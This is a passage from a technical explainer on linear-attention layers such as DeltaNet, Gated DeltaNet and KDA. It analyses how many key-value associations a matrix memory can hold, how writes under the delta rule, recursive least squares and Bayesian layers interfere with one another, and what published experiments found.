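| Additive writes, with gates on query and value | 85.4% | 72.1% | 30.9% | 29.1% |

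Reducing the erase gate to a single number hurts performance more than reducing the write gate to one, which supports the claim that finer erasing helps. Forcing the two gates to be equal lowers scores on the needle tests by 1 to 5 points, so making the gates independent helps less than making the erase gate fine-grained.

The last row complicates the case for the delta rule. Here the layer no longer subtracts old content before it writes. It applies the erase gate to the query instead and keeps the decay per key entry. This version does worse than the full model on every test, by up to 18 points. But it beats Gated DeltaNet and KDA, which both use the delta rule, on three of the four measures, all but the number test. So much of the progress since Gated DeltaNet could come from finer control in general over what enters and leaves the memory, and only part of it from finer erasing.

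Another comparison put RWKV-7's update rule into the same surrounding layer, with the same training data and state size. Over three runs, it averaged 28.5% on the six real tasks, against 29.9% for Gated DeltaNet-2. RWKV-7 also has separate vectors for erasing and writing, but a single learned signal, $a_t$, influences both. The gap is therefore consistent with the view that independent gates help, although the comparison tested only the update rule, not RWKV-7 as released.

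Hatamizadeh and colleagues at NVIDIA tested their own design. Cerruti and colleagues at ETH Zurich, including Imanol Schlag, first author on the original DeltaNet paper, got a less favourable result with smaller models. They trained 350-million-parameter models on 15 billion tokens and measured the loss on held-out text, where lower is better. Among their models without attention layers, trained with the Muon optimiser, KDA reached 2.290, DeltaNet 2.334, Gated DeltaNet 2.397 and Gated DeltaNet-2 2.415. Training with AdamW gave the same order.

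These are also single runs, and Cerruti and colleagues warn that they did not tune all the models equally. In shorter runs, the best learning rate depended strongly on the optimiser and the type of layer. Their results conflict with the NVIDIA result for ordinary language modelling, where Gated DeltaNet-2 predicted held-out text better than both Gated DeltaNet and KDA. They do not contradict the retrieval gains, because Cerruti and colleagues ran no needle tests and loss is an indirect measure of retrieval, since most words in ordinary text do not depend on a particular stored pair.

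## How many associations fit before they interfere?

Researchers report different capacities for a linear memory because they use different criteria for successful retrieval. If the readout has to equal the stored value, capacity grows with the number of entries in a key. Under argmax decoding, the readout only has to match the right value better than it matches any other candidate, and capacity grows almost as fast as the number of entries in the whole matrix.

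### Returning the stored value exactly

Let the $N$ keys be the columns of a matrix $K$ and the $N$ values the columns of a matrix $V$. Exact readout of every pair means $SK = V$. If the keys are linearly independent, so that none is a weighted sum of the others, the matrix

$$S = V\,(K^\top K)^{-1} K^\top$$

achieves this for any choice of values. But at most $d_k$ vectors with $d_k$ entries can be linearly independent. With more keys than that, at least one is a weighted sum of others, and its readout is the same weighted sum of their values, whatever we wanted to store under it. In the earlier 2 × 2 example, every matrix that returns $(1,\ 3)$ for $k_1$ and $(4,\ -1)$ for $k_2$ must return $(3.2,\ 1.8)$ for the key $(0,\ 1)$, because that key equals $0.8\,k_1 + 0.6\,k_2$.

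The purely additive rule also needs orthogonal keys. It produces $S = VK^\top$, so querying with the stored keys returns $V(K^\top K)$, which equals $V$ for arbitrary values only if $K^\top K$ is the identity matrix. For example, the keys $k_1 = (1,\ 0)$ and $k_2 = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ are independent but not orthogonal, so after two additive writes, the query $k_1$ returns $v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$. The formula above avoids this error by storing $v_1$ under the address $(1,\ -0.75)$, which is orthogonal to $k_2$, and $v_2$ under $(0,\ 1.25)$, which is orthogonal to $k_1$.

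Each corrected address depends on both keys, so a layer would need the later key when it writes the earlier pair. The delta rule partly solves this by correcting the readout for the current key, although a correction can make the readouts for older pairs less accurate.

With $d_k = 128$ the limit is 128 pairs, but a memory that full would be sensitive to small errors in the query. If 128 keys point in random directions, on average only 1/128 of a key's squared length lies outside the space spanned by the other 127. To separate the keys, the matrix has to magnify that small remainder, which also magnifies any small difference between a query and the key it should match. Such differences are normal in trained layers, which compute queries and keys with different weight matrices.

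### How noisy is an additive readout?

To see what happens with overlapping keys, suppose that the keys are independent random vectors of length 1 and that every value has length 1. A query equal to $k_i$ then returns

$$S k_i = v_i + \sum_{j \neq i} v_j\,(k_j^\top k_i).$$

The sum is noise. To find its size, rotate the coordinates so that $k_i$ lies along the first axis. The overlap $k_j^\top k_i$ is then the first entry of a random unit vector. The squares of all $d_k$ entries add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same average, so the average squared overlap is $1/d_k$. Overlaps with different keys are independent and average zero, so the cross terms vanish in expectation. This leaves

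$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert \sum_{j \neq i} v_j\,(k_j^\top k_i)\Big\rVert^2 = \frac{N-1}{d_k},$$

against a squared signal of 1. With $d_k = 128$, 14 pairs produce noise with about a tenth of the signal's power, and 129 pairs produce noise as strong as the signal.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, derive nearly the same ratio, $N/d_k$, for keys and values with normally distributed entries. They conclude that reliable recall requires $N$ to be at most on the order of $d_k$, and use this to explain why linear-attention models often do poorly at precise retrieval from long texts.

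Placing the keys more carefully would help only a little. Ghriss and Chakraborty (2026), in *Kernelized Linear Attention*, apply the Welch bound, a result from 1974 about how far apart unit vectors can be. For any $N > d_k$ of them, at least two have a squared overlap of

$$\frac{N - d_k}{d_k\,(N-1)}$$

or more. If every overlap had exactly this size, the noise would have a power of $N/d_k - 1$ instead of $(N-1)/d_k$. For 1,000 keys with 128 entries, that is 6.8 instead of 7.8. In this ideal arrangement the signal stays stronger than the noise up to $2d_k = 256$ pairs, about twice as many as with random keys.

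### Choosing the right value from a list

Now suppose that the model scores each of the $N$ stored values by its dot product with the readout and picks the highest. Let the values be random unit vectors too, independent of the keys. The right value scores 1 plus some noise. A wrong candidate $v_c$, stored under the key $k_c$, scores

$$v_c^\top S k_i = v_c^\top v_i + k_c^\top k_i + \sum_{j \neq i,c} (v_c^\top v_j)(k_j^\top k_i).$$

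The overlap between the two values has variance $1/d_v$, and the overlap between the two keys has variance $1/d_k$. Each term in the sum is a product of two independent overlaps, so its variance is only $1/(d_k d_v)$. Altogether, the wrong candidate's score has variance

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{N-2}{d_k d_v} + \frac{1}{d_k} + \frac{1}{d_v}.$$

The noise in the readout has a total power of about $N/d_k$, spread over $d_v$ directions. Most of it doesn't affect a given candidate's score, which includes only the part along that candidate's direction.

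The table shows the results of both calculations for $d_k = d_v = 128$. The last column is an estimate that assumes the scores are independent and normally distributed.

| Stored pairs | Noise power in the readout (signal = 1) | Standard deviation of a wrong score (right score ≈ 1) | Queries for which the right value wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.49 | 0.14 | over 99.9% |
| 128 | 0.99 | 0.15 | over 99.9% |
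| 350 | 2.7 | 0.19 | 99.5% |
| 500 | 3.9 | 0.21 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 7.8 | 0.28 | 65% |
| 2,000 | 15.6 | 0.37 | 23% |

With 500 stored pairs, the noise in the readout has almost four times the power of the signal, but the correct value still scores highest for 96% of the queries.

For large $N$, the highest of $N$ independent normal scores is about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$. If we drop the two smaller terms of $\sigma^2$, this reaches the correct value's score of 1 when $d_k d_v \approx 2N \ln N$. Capacity under argmax decoding therefore grows like $d^2$, up to a logarithmic factor. This factor appears because the correct value must score higher than every competitor, and the highest competing score tends to rise with the number of competitors.

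In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved a theorem of this kind for facts stored in a transformer's trained weights, which they modelled with the same sum of outer products. They assume that keys and values are fixed, independent random vectors on the unit sphere, and that distinct keys have distinct values. Under argmax decoding, the sum then retrieves all $N$ pairs with high probability if $d^2$ exceeds $N$ times a power of $\log N$. They also trained linear memories and found that $d^2$ had to grow in proportion to $N \log N$ to keep accuracy at 99% or higher.

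The theorem depends on keys that overlap slightly. With one-hot keys, which have a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere, the capacity is only $d$, because only $d$ such keys exist.

The assumption about distinct values matters more for language, because keys in ordinary text often share values. A list of people and their home cities, for example, may name Paris fifty times. Suppose that $N$ keys share $M$ values equally. The score of a wrong value then includes the overlaps of all $N/M$ keys stored with it, and these add up along one direction instead of spreading over many. The variance of the score is therefore about $N/(M d_k)$, without the division by $d_v$. For 1,000 keys, 10 values and $d_k = 128$, the standard deviation is 0.88, almost as large as the right value's score. Nichani and colleagues note that capacity can fall to about $d$ if keys share values.

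### What the best possible matrix adds

Two papers from 2026 replace the unspecified logarithms with an exact constant. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) assumes normally distributed keys and values with $d$ entries and an average squared length of 1. It proves that, for large $N$ and $d$, some matrix retrieves all $N$ pairs if $d^2$ is above $2N\ln N$ by any fixed percentage, and that no matrix does if $d^2$ is below $2N\ln N$ by any fixed percentage. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) gives the same threshold, written as $N \ln N / d^2 = 1/2$, but derives it with methods from statistical physics for a simpler problem in which each key has its own independent set of competing values.

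A plain sum of outer products needs $d^2 > 8N\ln N$ to store $N$ pairs. For $d = 128$, this limits it to about 350 pairs, compared with about 1,160 for the best matrix.

The sum does worse because the right scores also fluctuate. The gap between a right score and a wrong one has a mean of 1 and a variance of about $2N/d^2$, so the wrong score is higher with a probability of roughly $e^{-d^2/4N}$. Recalling every association correctly requires the right score to be higher in about $N^2$ such comparisons, and the expected number of failures, $N^2 e^{-d^2/4N}$, vanishes only when $d^2$ is above $8N\ln N$. A typical query succeeds up to a much higher load, and between the two thresholds the sum fails on a minority of queries.

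An optimal matrix recovers this minority by making the right scores more even, whereas the sum leaves some needlessly high and others too low. When Giorlandino and colleagues trained matrices by gradient descent, the right scores clustered just above the typical highest wrong score, while the wrong scores remained normally distributed.

Barnfield and colleagues prove that the better threshold can be reached by correcting a sum. They store every pair in most of the dimensions, find the queries whose margin is too small, and use the remaining dimensions to add a correction for each of those queries in proportion to its shortfall. The method is hardly practical, because the share of dimensions reserved for corrections shrinks very slowly with $N$. At $d = 128$ and 1,000 pairs, their formula would reserve 100 of the 128.

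For random keys, no update rule, including the delta rule, can exceed the threshold of $2N\ln N$, because it holds for any matrix. A recurrent layer will have trouble reaching this threshold because the best matrix depends on all the pairs together, but the layer must write each pair before reading the next.

Capacity falls only slowly as the matrix's rank drops below full. Giorlandino and colleagues find that the threshold for $N \ln N/d^2$ drops from 0.50 at full rank to 0.46 at half rank and 0.31 at quarter rank. They prove that matrices of these ranks can store that many pairs, but their proof that no more will fit covers reduced rank only in the simpler problem with separate competitors.

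All these figures are rough for a head of realistic size. Giorlandino and colleagues found in experiments that trained matrices stored more pairs than the formula predicts, and the discrepancy shrinks only like $1/\log N$. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction of $-3N \ln\ln N$ to the required $d^2$, which would raise the estimate for $d = 128$ from 1,160 to about 1,830. For the plain sum, including the dropped terms $1/d_k$ and $1/d_v$ lowers the estimate. With them, 350 pairs give about two expected failures in 122,150 comparisons, so retrieval would probably fail for one or two queries.

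### Enlarging the key space

The strict limit depends on the length of the key, so a layer can raise it with a feature map $\phi$ that expands the key's $d_k$ entries into $D$ features. The state becomes a $d_v \times D$ matrix, with room for $D$ independent keys. The feature map of Katharopoulos and colleagues does not raise the limit, because it acts on each entry separately and leaves $D = d_k$.

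Schlag and colleagues proposed a map that multiplies pairs of entries, which they call deterministic parameter-free projection (DPFP). With $r(x) = \max(0, x)$, it turns a key with two entries into four features:

$$\phi(k) = \big(r(k_1)r(k_2),\; r(-k_1)r(k_2),\; r(k_1)r(-k_2),\; r(-k_1)r(-k_2)\big).$$

At most one of the four features is non-zero, depending on the signs of the key's entries, so keys from different quadrants of the plane become orthogonal. The map therefore allows four orthogonal keys instead of two. But keys from the same quadrant become harder to separate. For example, $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $(0.8,\ 0.6)$ both map to $(0.48,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0)$. For longer keys, DPFP produces $2\nu d_k$ features, where $\nu$ is a whole number chosen by the designer.

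Ghriss and Chakraborty study a map that replaces each key and query with all products of two of its entries. Their similarity becomes $(k^\top q)^2$, which reduces a typical overlap between 128-entry vectors from 0.09 to 0.008. In an idealised analysis that assumes all overlaps equal the Welch bound, the number of pairs at which noise matches the signal rises from $2d_k$ to about $d_k^2$, or from 256 to about 16,600 for $d_k = 128$.

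But the state grows just as much. A key with 128 entries has 8,256 distinct pairwise products, so the state becomes 64.5 times as large, and the number of key-value pairs per stored number stays almost the same. The idealised figure also cannot be reached, because at most 8,256 vectors with 128 real entries can all have the same minimal overlap. For random keys, the average fourth power of an overlap is $3/(d_k(d_k+2))$. If the values average to zero, this puts the break-even point at about 5,500 pairs. Otherwise, their common part accumulates in every readout, because squared similarities are never negative.

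The map therefore increases capacity by using more memory, but it adds no trained parameters because the layer still computes keys of the original length. Even with 64 entries per key, the full version has 2,080 features, which Ghriss and Chakraborty consider borderline for current hardware. They also use less demanding versions that split the key into blocks.

Softmax attention, with its exponential similarity, is the extreme case of this trade-off. Zhong and colleagues estimate that a head with 128 entries could hold about 900 million random pairs before noise equaled the signal. The exponential similarity has an infinite-dimensional feature map, so no fixed-size state can match this.

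### Two retrieval experiments

Schlag and colleagues tested the strict limit with a synthetic task. The model read a list of key-value pairs with no repeated keys or values, then a query containing one of the keys. The values were one-hot vectors, and the model learned the key vectors. The loss was the squared difference between the readout and the correct value. Keys had 64 entries before the feature map, and every linear model used additive writes. The number of pairs rose from 20 to 600 in steps of 20.

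| Similarity | Features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Function of Katharopoulos and colleagues | 64 | Errors from about 60 pairs |
| DPFP, $\nu = 1$ | 128 | Errors as the list approaches 128 pairs |
| DPFP, $\nu = 2$ | 256 | Errors as the list approaches 256 pairs |
| DPFP, $\nu = 3$ | 384 | Errors as the list approaches 384 pairs |
| FAVOR+, a random approximation of the exponential | 128 to 1,024 | Never reached zero loss |
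| Softmax | Unlimited | Best overall, but did not fully converge above 500 pairs |

For all four deterministic maps, errors began when the number of stored associations was close to the number of features, as the theory predicts. The FAVOR+ results show that more features do not help if the map itself adds noise. FAVOR+ computes its features from random vectors, and during training it draws new ones for every batch.

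The result applies only to exact readout. With one-hot values and keys of length 1, a wrong candidate's score is the overlap between its key and the query, which is always below the correct candidate's score of 1. Argmax decoding would therefore succeed for any number of distinct keys. However, one-hot values for 600 symbols need 600 entries each, so the state grows with the list.

In their other experiment, the model had to return the latest value written to each key. Schlag and colleagues drew 40 pairs from 20 keys and 20 values with replacement, so the same key could receive a new value several times. The additive rule failed even though they used DPFP with $\nu = 1$, which has ample capacity for 20 keys. The delta rule reached a lower loss than the additive rule and two versions of an update rule from the group's earlier work, and its loss remained the lowest as they increased the number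 of keys in steps to 200.

The additive rule fails with 20 keys because it never removes the old value when a key is rewritten, not because it runs out of space. A larger key space would not fix this, so failures on rewritten keys should not count as evidence about capacity.

### Which criterion applies inside a language model?

No step in a language model requires a readout to equal a stored value. RMSNorm discards the readout's length, and the model scores each vocabulary token by a dot product with the rescaled readout on the direct route to the prediction. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest score, so it is much closer to argmax decoding than to exact readout. The candidates are now all the tokens in the vocabulary, but their number $M$ matters only through $\sqrt{2\ln M}$, which is 3.7 for 1,000 candidates and 4.9 for 150,000.

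Noise also weakens the head's influence on the final prediction, an effect the argmax calculation leaves out. With 1,000 pairs in a head with $d_k = 128$, the right value accounts for only about a third of the readout's length. Since RMSNorm fixes the total length, the head's contribution to the right token's score shrinks to about a third of its noise-free size, while other heads and layers contribute at full strength. The model can therefore predict the wrong token even when the right value scores highest within the head.

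Accuracy matters more if a later layer uses the retrieved vector as an address, because noise in the vector causes a mismatch between query and key in the next lookup. These errors can build up over several lookups.

Later layers can also make retrieval easier by using other information to choose among several plausible values. If the sentence calls for a city, a shortlist with only one city on it is enough. Barnfield and colleagues analyse a criterion of this kind, which guarantees that the right value ranks within a given top fraction of the candidates. The logarithm disappears because the right value no longer has to beat every competitor. For a well-chosen matrix and nearly all keys, their formula allows about $0.12\,d^2$ pairs for the top 1% and about $0.25\,d^2$ for the top 10%. With $d = 128$, this means about 2,000 pairs with a shortlist of 20 values, or 4,000 with a shortlist of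 400.

Several heads may also store the same association. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the output projection can then reduce noise by averaging over heads. Averaging helps only to the extent that the noise differs between heads, because heads with the same keys, values and query produce the same error.

Schlag and colleagues found some evidence that the strict limit does not constrain ordinary language modelling. In a small model with eight heads, they doubled the number of features per head from 16 to 32, using either DPFP or FAVOR+. With additive writes, neither version predicted Wikipedia text better than the model with 16 features, and doubling the number again did not help. They suggest that language modelling may not require exact retrieval. Replacing additive writes with the delta rule did improve both versions.

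## When does writing one association damage another?

A write changes the readout for every key that overlaps with the current one. To find the change under the delta rule, multiply both sides of the update by an older key $k_i$:

$$S_t k_i = S_{t-1}k_i + \beta_t\,(k_i^\top k_t)\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t).$$

The last term is the change that the write causes in the readout for $k_i$. It equals the write error, scaled by the write strength and by the overlap between $k_i$ and $k_t$. An additive write changes the same readout by $(k_i^\top k_t)\,v_t$.

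If the keys overlap, addition disturbs the older readout even when the state already returned the new value before the write. The delta rule does no damage in that case because the write error is zero. But when the write error is larger than the new value, a full-strength delta-rule write does more damage than addition.

### Two overlapping keys

Suppose a single-row state stores the value 1 under the key $(1,\ 0)$ and then the value −1 under the key $(0.6,\ 0.8)$, so the keys have an overlap of 0.6. The table compares both rules with a state that returns both values exactly.

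| Rule | Final state | Readout for the older key (should be 1) | Readout for the newer key (should be −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | $(0.4,\ -0.8)$ | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Delta rule, $\beta = 1$ | $(0.04,\ -1.28)$ | 0.04 | −1 |
| Exact solution | $(1,\ -2)$ | 1 | −1 |

After the first write, both rules have the state $(1,\ 0)$, which returns 0.6 for the second key. The delta rule must lower this to −1, so its write error is −1.6 and the older readout changes by 0.6 × (−1.6) = −0.96. Addition changes the older readout by only −0.6. The delta rule recalls the newest pair exactly but almost erases the older one.

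Whether addition or the delta rule does more damage to the older pair depends on how similar the values are. For two values of length 1 with dot product $c$, stored under keys with a positive overlap $\rho$, the error that the delta rule writes for the second pair has a squared length of $1 - 2\rho c + \rho^2$. Addition writes the second value itself, which has a squared length of 1, so the delta rule does less damage only if $c > \rho/2$. At an overlap of 0.6, this requires a dot product above 0.3. If the values are unrelated or opposed, addition does less damage.

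The delta rule still takes a step towards the exact solution. With $\beta = 1$ and a unit key, each write moves the state to the nearest one that returns the current value, which never increases its distance from a state that returns all the values. In the example, the distance to $(1,\ -2)$ falls from 2.24 for the empty state to 2 after the first write and 1.2 after the second. With addition, the final distance is 1.34.

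Repeating the two pairs reduces the error in the older readout from 0.96 to 0.35 on the second pass and to 0.12 on the third. Each additional pass multiplies the error by 0.36, the square of the overlap, so the state converges on $(1,\ -2)$. But a language model reads its input only once, so most pairs get a single step.

### Damage over many writes

When many pairs are written, these side effects make the delta rule retain mostly recent ones, even without a decay gate. Suppose all keys and values are independent random vectors of length 1 and $\beta = 1$. Averaged over the direction of the new key, each write multiplies the readout for an older key by $1 - 1/d_k$, so about $e^{-n/d_k}$ of the old value remains after $n$ further writes. Once the state has filled up, the average squared length of a readout stays at 1. The old value contributes about $e^{-2n/d_k}$ of this, and the remaining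 $1 - e^{-2n/d_k}$ is noise.

For $d_k = 128$, the delta rule loses half of a stored value after 88 later writes. Addition keeps the whole value but accumulates noise, which has about four times the signal's power after 512 pairs. Judged by this ratio of noise to signal, the delta rule returns the newest hundred or so of those 512 pairs more cleanly than addition does, and the rest less cleanly. A trained layer can slow the delta rule's loss of stored values by choosing a smaller $\beta$ for unimportant tokens.

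*DeltaNet-PC* (Morrill and Zemel, 2026) compared additive writes with the delta rule in a memory filled to its strict limit. The model stored a sequence of 256 tokens in a 256 × 256 state and then had to reproduce it. Morrill and Zemel trained it with predictive coding, which adjusts weights using errors available at each step instead of sending gradients back through the whole sequence. Over three runs, the model recalled 66% of the tokens with additive writes and 26% with the delta rule, compared with 10% for guessing.

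This test is particularly hard for the delta rule. Recitation starts with the oldest pair, which later writes have damaged most, and the model forms each new key from the token it has just produced, so an early mistake can cause later ones. The comparison also used a delta rule that always wrote at full strength. The result shows that the delta rule can perform worse than addition, but a DeltaNet with a learned write strength might do better.

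### Keeping a record of the overlaps

In the same test, a third rule, recursive least squares, recalled every token. It chooses the change $\Delta$ to the state by minimising

$$\tfrac12\lVert (v_t - S_{t-1}k_t) - \Delta k_t\rVert^2 \;+\; \tfrac12\sum_{i<t}\lVert \Delta k_i\rVert^2 \;+\; \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert_F^2 .$$

The first term is the error that remains on the current pair. The second adds up the squared side effects on all earlier keys, and the third, with a small constant $\varepsilon$, discourages large changes. The layer doesn't have to store the earlier keys to compute the second term, because it depends on them only through the overlap matrix $C_{t-1} = \sum_{i<t} k_i k_i^\top$. With $P_{t-1} = (C_{t-1} + \varepsilon I)^{-1}$, the best update is

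$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \frac{(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,(P_{t-1}k_t)^\top}{1 + k_t^\top P_{t-1}k_t}.$$

The layer computes the same write error as the delta rule but writes it using a corrected key, $P_{t-1}k_t$. Multiplying by $P_{t-1}$ shrinks the key's components along directions that earlier keys have used and leaves its components along unused directions large. In the two-key example with $\varepsilon$ close to zero, the first key has used the first entry, so the second write goes almost entirely into the second entry, and the state reaches $(1,\ -2)$ after one pass.

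The layer can also apply the correction when it reads. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (Tumma, Loo and Rus, 2026) proves that writing additively and multiplying each query by the up-to-date inverse $P_t$ gives exactly the same outputs as recursive least squares. In the example, the additive state is $(0.4,\ -0.8)$ and the correction turns the query $(1,\ 0)$ into $(1,\ -0.75)$, so the readout is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. The additive writes destroyed no information, and the overlap matrix is enough to undo the distortion they caused in the readouts. With more than $d_k$ keys, both versions return the best least-squares compromise.

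Both versions need a second matrix with $d_k \times d_k$ entries, which doubles the memory of a square state. Recursive least squares also has to update $P$ one token at a time. This makes training slow, because fast implementations of linear attention process whole blocks of tokens in parallel.

MesaNet, a layer by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, applies the correction to the query. It accumulates the overlap matrix, a step that parallelises well, and uses conjugate gradients, an iterative method, to approximate each token's corrected query. Tumma and colleagues report that the method takes several iterations and is prone to numerical instability during training.

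Another drawback of exact least squares is that it weights old and new pairs equally. If the layer writes 1 and then −1 under the same key, the readout is 0, as it is under addition. A layer that protects every earlier readout therefore cannot replace an obsolete one.

### A cheaper correction

Tumma and colleagues keep only the diagonal of the overlap matrix, which holds a running sum of squares for each key entry. The layer reads with the original key but writes with a modified key, with heavily used entries scaled down and the others scaled up. To keep training stable, they limit each scaling factor to between 1/1.5 and 1.5 in their experiments and let the running sums decay.

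In the two-key example, factors at these limits turn the second key into the write address $(0.4,\ 1.2)$. If we set the write strength so that the newest readout is exact, the older one is 0.47 instead of 0.04. The correction works here because the first key lies along a coordinate axis. If the first key were $(0.71,\ 0.71)$, both running sums would be equal and a diagonal correction could not single out the direction in use. Tumma and colleagues found that, in one layer of a trained 340-million-parameter DeltaNet, the main directions of the overlap matrix were fairly well aligned with the axes.

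The extra computation slowed training by about 10%, but the preconditioned Gated DeltaNet still trained more than 20% faster than MesaNet. The table gives the average accuracy on five tasks that require retrieving information from a passage.

| Base model | Parameters | Standard | Preconditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 340 million | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 340 million | 24.8% | 26.2% |
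| KDA | 340 million | 25.9% | 26.8% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1 billion | 33.9% | 35.0% |
| KDA | 1 billion | 34.6% | 34.9% |

All the averages improve, but by less than 1.5 points. At 1 billion parameters, both models get worse at one of the five tasks, extracting facts from documents in the FDA set. Either collisions between keys cause only a small share of the errors on these tasks, or the diagonal misses most of those collisions.

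### Treating the state as an uncertain estimate

Dowling, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Memory by Design*, keep the full matrix and also allow for overwriting. Their Bayesian Layer treats the state as an estimate of the correct associations and carries a covariance matrix $P$, which measures how uncertain the readout is in each key direction. Before a write, the layer increases the uncertainty, and then it uses the result to choose the address:

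$$\bar P_t = A_t P_{t-1} A_t^\top + \ell_t^2 I, \qquad u_t = \bar P_t k_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1}A_t + \frac{(v_t - S_{t-1}A_t k_t)\,u_t^\top}{r_t^2 + k_t^\top u_t}.$$

$A_t$ is a diagonal decay matrix, and the layer computes the noise levels $\ell_t$ and $r_t$ from the current token. After each write, the layer reduces the uncertainty along $u_t$. If $A_t = I$, $\ell_t = 0$ and $r_t = 1$, the update is recursive least squares. A positive $\ell_t$ gives old evidence less weight, so a new value can replace an old one. Resetting $\bar P_t$ to a multiple of the identity before each write gives the delta rule, so the delta rule ignores the directions of earlier keys.

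To isolate the effect of the matrix, Dowling and colleagues used two keys, A and B, with a known overlap. They wrote B's value repeatedly, then A's value many times, and then queried B. We can calculate what the delta rule should do in a simpler case, with unrelated values and full-strength writes in the order A, B, A. At an overlap of 0.92, the readout for B is $0.15\,v_B + 0.78\,v_A$, so A's value has the larger weight. Writing A again changes nothing because the write error is now zero, whereas under addition every repetition increases the damage.

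In the experiment, when the keys of A and B had an overlap of 0.92, retrieval of B settled below chance under the delta rule and kept falling towards zero under addition. The Bayesian Layer still returned B's value, because repeated writes to B had left little uncertainty along B's key, and later writes went into the part of A's key orthogonal to it.

The advantage persisted in trained models. Dowling and colleagues trained the models with overlaps of up to 0.80 and at most 8 writes to A, then tested them with overlaps of up to 0.95 and 64 writes. The Bayesian Layer still favored the right value, while the delta-rule model came to favor the wrong one. A version of the Bayesian Layer that reset its covariance at every step behaved like the delta rule, so the difference came from the covariance's record of past keys.

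The Bayesian Layer was also tested on multi-query associative recall (MQAR), a synthetic task in which a model reads key-value pairs and then has to recall the values of several keys. In a variant where some keys receive a new value partway through, it answered about 88% of the queries correctly, against about 60% for Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2. The extra matrix thus didn't prevent the layer from overwriting old values.

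The gains in a language model were smaller. Dowling and colleagues replaced four layers of a trained 340-million-parameter Gated DeltaNet with Bayesian Layers and trained the modified model on 400 million tokens to imitate the original. As a control, they trained the same four layers of the original for the same length of time. The table shows average accuracy on needle tests.

| Model | 2K tokens | 4K | 8K | 16K |
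|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gated DeltaNet | 49.5% | 31.1% | 16.8% | 7.9% |
| Original with further training | 48.5% | 31.6% | 16.1% | 8.4% |
| Four Bayesian Layers | 50.8% | 34.0% | 20.0% | 8.8% |

The control rules out extra training as the explanation. But the modified model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) was 2.5 to 2.7% higher than the original's, and it scored 7.5 points lower on one of the single-needle tests. Dowling and colleagues trained it only once. Each Bayesian head also has at least one additional $d_k \times d_k$ matrix, so part of the gain could come from the extra memory.

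### A collapse well below capacity

*Variational Linear Attention* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) makes the strongest claim of damage. It trained two-layer models on MQAR, with four heads per layer and 32-dimensional keys. DeltaNet answered 97% of the queries correctly with 4 pairs, 73% with 8, 10% with 12 and 1% with 24. Although a single head of this size can hold 32 pairs exactly, the score at 24 pairs was about as low as guessing among all 128 symbols. The paper's own layer, which keeps an inverse matrix as in recursive least squares but rescales the write address to length 1, scored 100% throughout.

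Pandey and Singh conclude that DeltaNet cannot protect old associations from recent writes. However, the rule they give for DeltaNet is different from the published one:

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\big(\beta_t I - k_t k_t^\top\big) + v_t k_t^\top .$$

Here $\beta_t$ shrinks the whole state at every token, whereas in DeltaNet it scales the write error. At a constant $\beta = 0.9$, a pair whose key is orthogonal to all later keys keeps only 8% of its strength after 24 tokens, while in DeltaNet it would keep all of it.

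The side effects of the published rule are too small to explain a score of 1%. With 24 random 32-dimensional keys and $\beta = 1$, the oldest pair keeps 48% of its value on average, and the newest is exact. A model that had lost every pair except the newest would still answer 1 query in 24 correctly, or about 4%, as long as the query tokens did not overwrite that pair. A trained DeltaNet can prevent such overwriting by setting $\beta$ close to zero for the query tokens.

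The results for softmax attention suggest a problem with training. Softmax attention has no fixed-size state to overfill, yet it scored only 26% with 4 pairs and about 15% with 8. These scores are close to 1 in 4 and 1 in 8, as expected from guessing among the values in the list without matching them to keys. Pandey and Singh list no short convolution among the shared network's components, and one would have helped connect each value with the key before it. Still, their own layer learned the task in the same network, so the setup did not make it impossible.

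Pandey and Singh did not test the version of their layer that could have settled the matter, in which the matrix stays fixed at a multiple of the identity. The update then becomes the published delta rule with unit keys and $\beta = 1$. They list an accuracy of 9.1% for this version with 16 pairs, but they took the figure from linear attention, assuming that the write error is about equal to the value. This assumption removes the correction that distinguishes the delta rule from addition.

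In separate work, Morrill and Zemel trained a standard DeltaNet of width 256 on MQAR with 512-token sequences and 8,192 symbols, and it answered every query correctly. This was a single run with a larger model, so it doesn't show what happens with 24 pairs and 32-entry keys. But this result and the failure of softmax attention together make the altered rule and the training setup more likely causes of the collapse than the delta rule itself.

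### A conflict that no single state can resolve

Some collisions remain under any update rule. *Integral DeltaNet* (Oh, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three keys of length 1 in a plane, where $k_1 = k_2 + k_3$. For instance, $k_1$ could be $(1,\ 0)$, with $k_2$ and $k_3$ at 60 degrees on either side. A layer stores "No" under $k_1$, then "Yes" under $k_2$ and under $k_3$. The vectors for the two answers are orthogonal, with squared lengths of 2 for "No" and 1 for "Yes". The layer is then queried with one of the three keys, chosen at random, and returns the answer with the higher score.

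Linear attention outputs "No" for all three keys because the first pair dominates each readout, so two of its outputs are wrong. Mamba-2, DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet can weaken the first pair enough to get both "Yes" outputs right, but then they get the "No" wrong. Oh and colleagues prove that the error rate of these three models cannot fall below 1/3 for any choice of gates.

To prove this, let $m_i$ be the score of "Yes" minus the score of "No" for key $k_i$. Since $k_1 = k_2 + k_3$ and every readout is linear, $S k_1 = S k_2 + S k_3$, and therefore $m_1 = m_2 + m_3$. If $m_2$ and $m_3$ are positive, as the two "Yes" answers require, $m_1$ is also positive and the first answer is wrong. This holds for any matrix $S$, so recursive least squares and the Bayesian Layer would fail as well. The example has three keys in two dimensions, one more than the strict limit, and argmax decoding doesn't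 help because the linear dependence among the keys contradicts the required answers.

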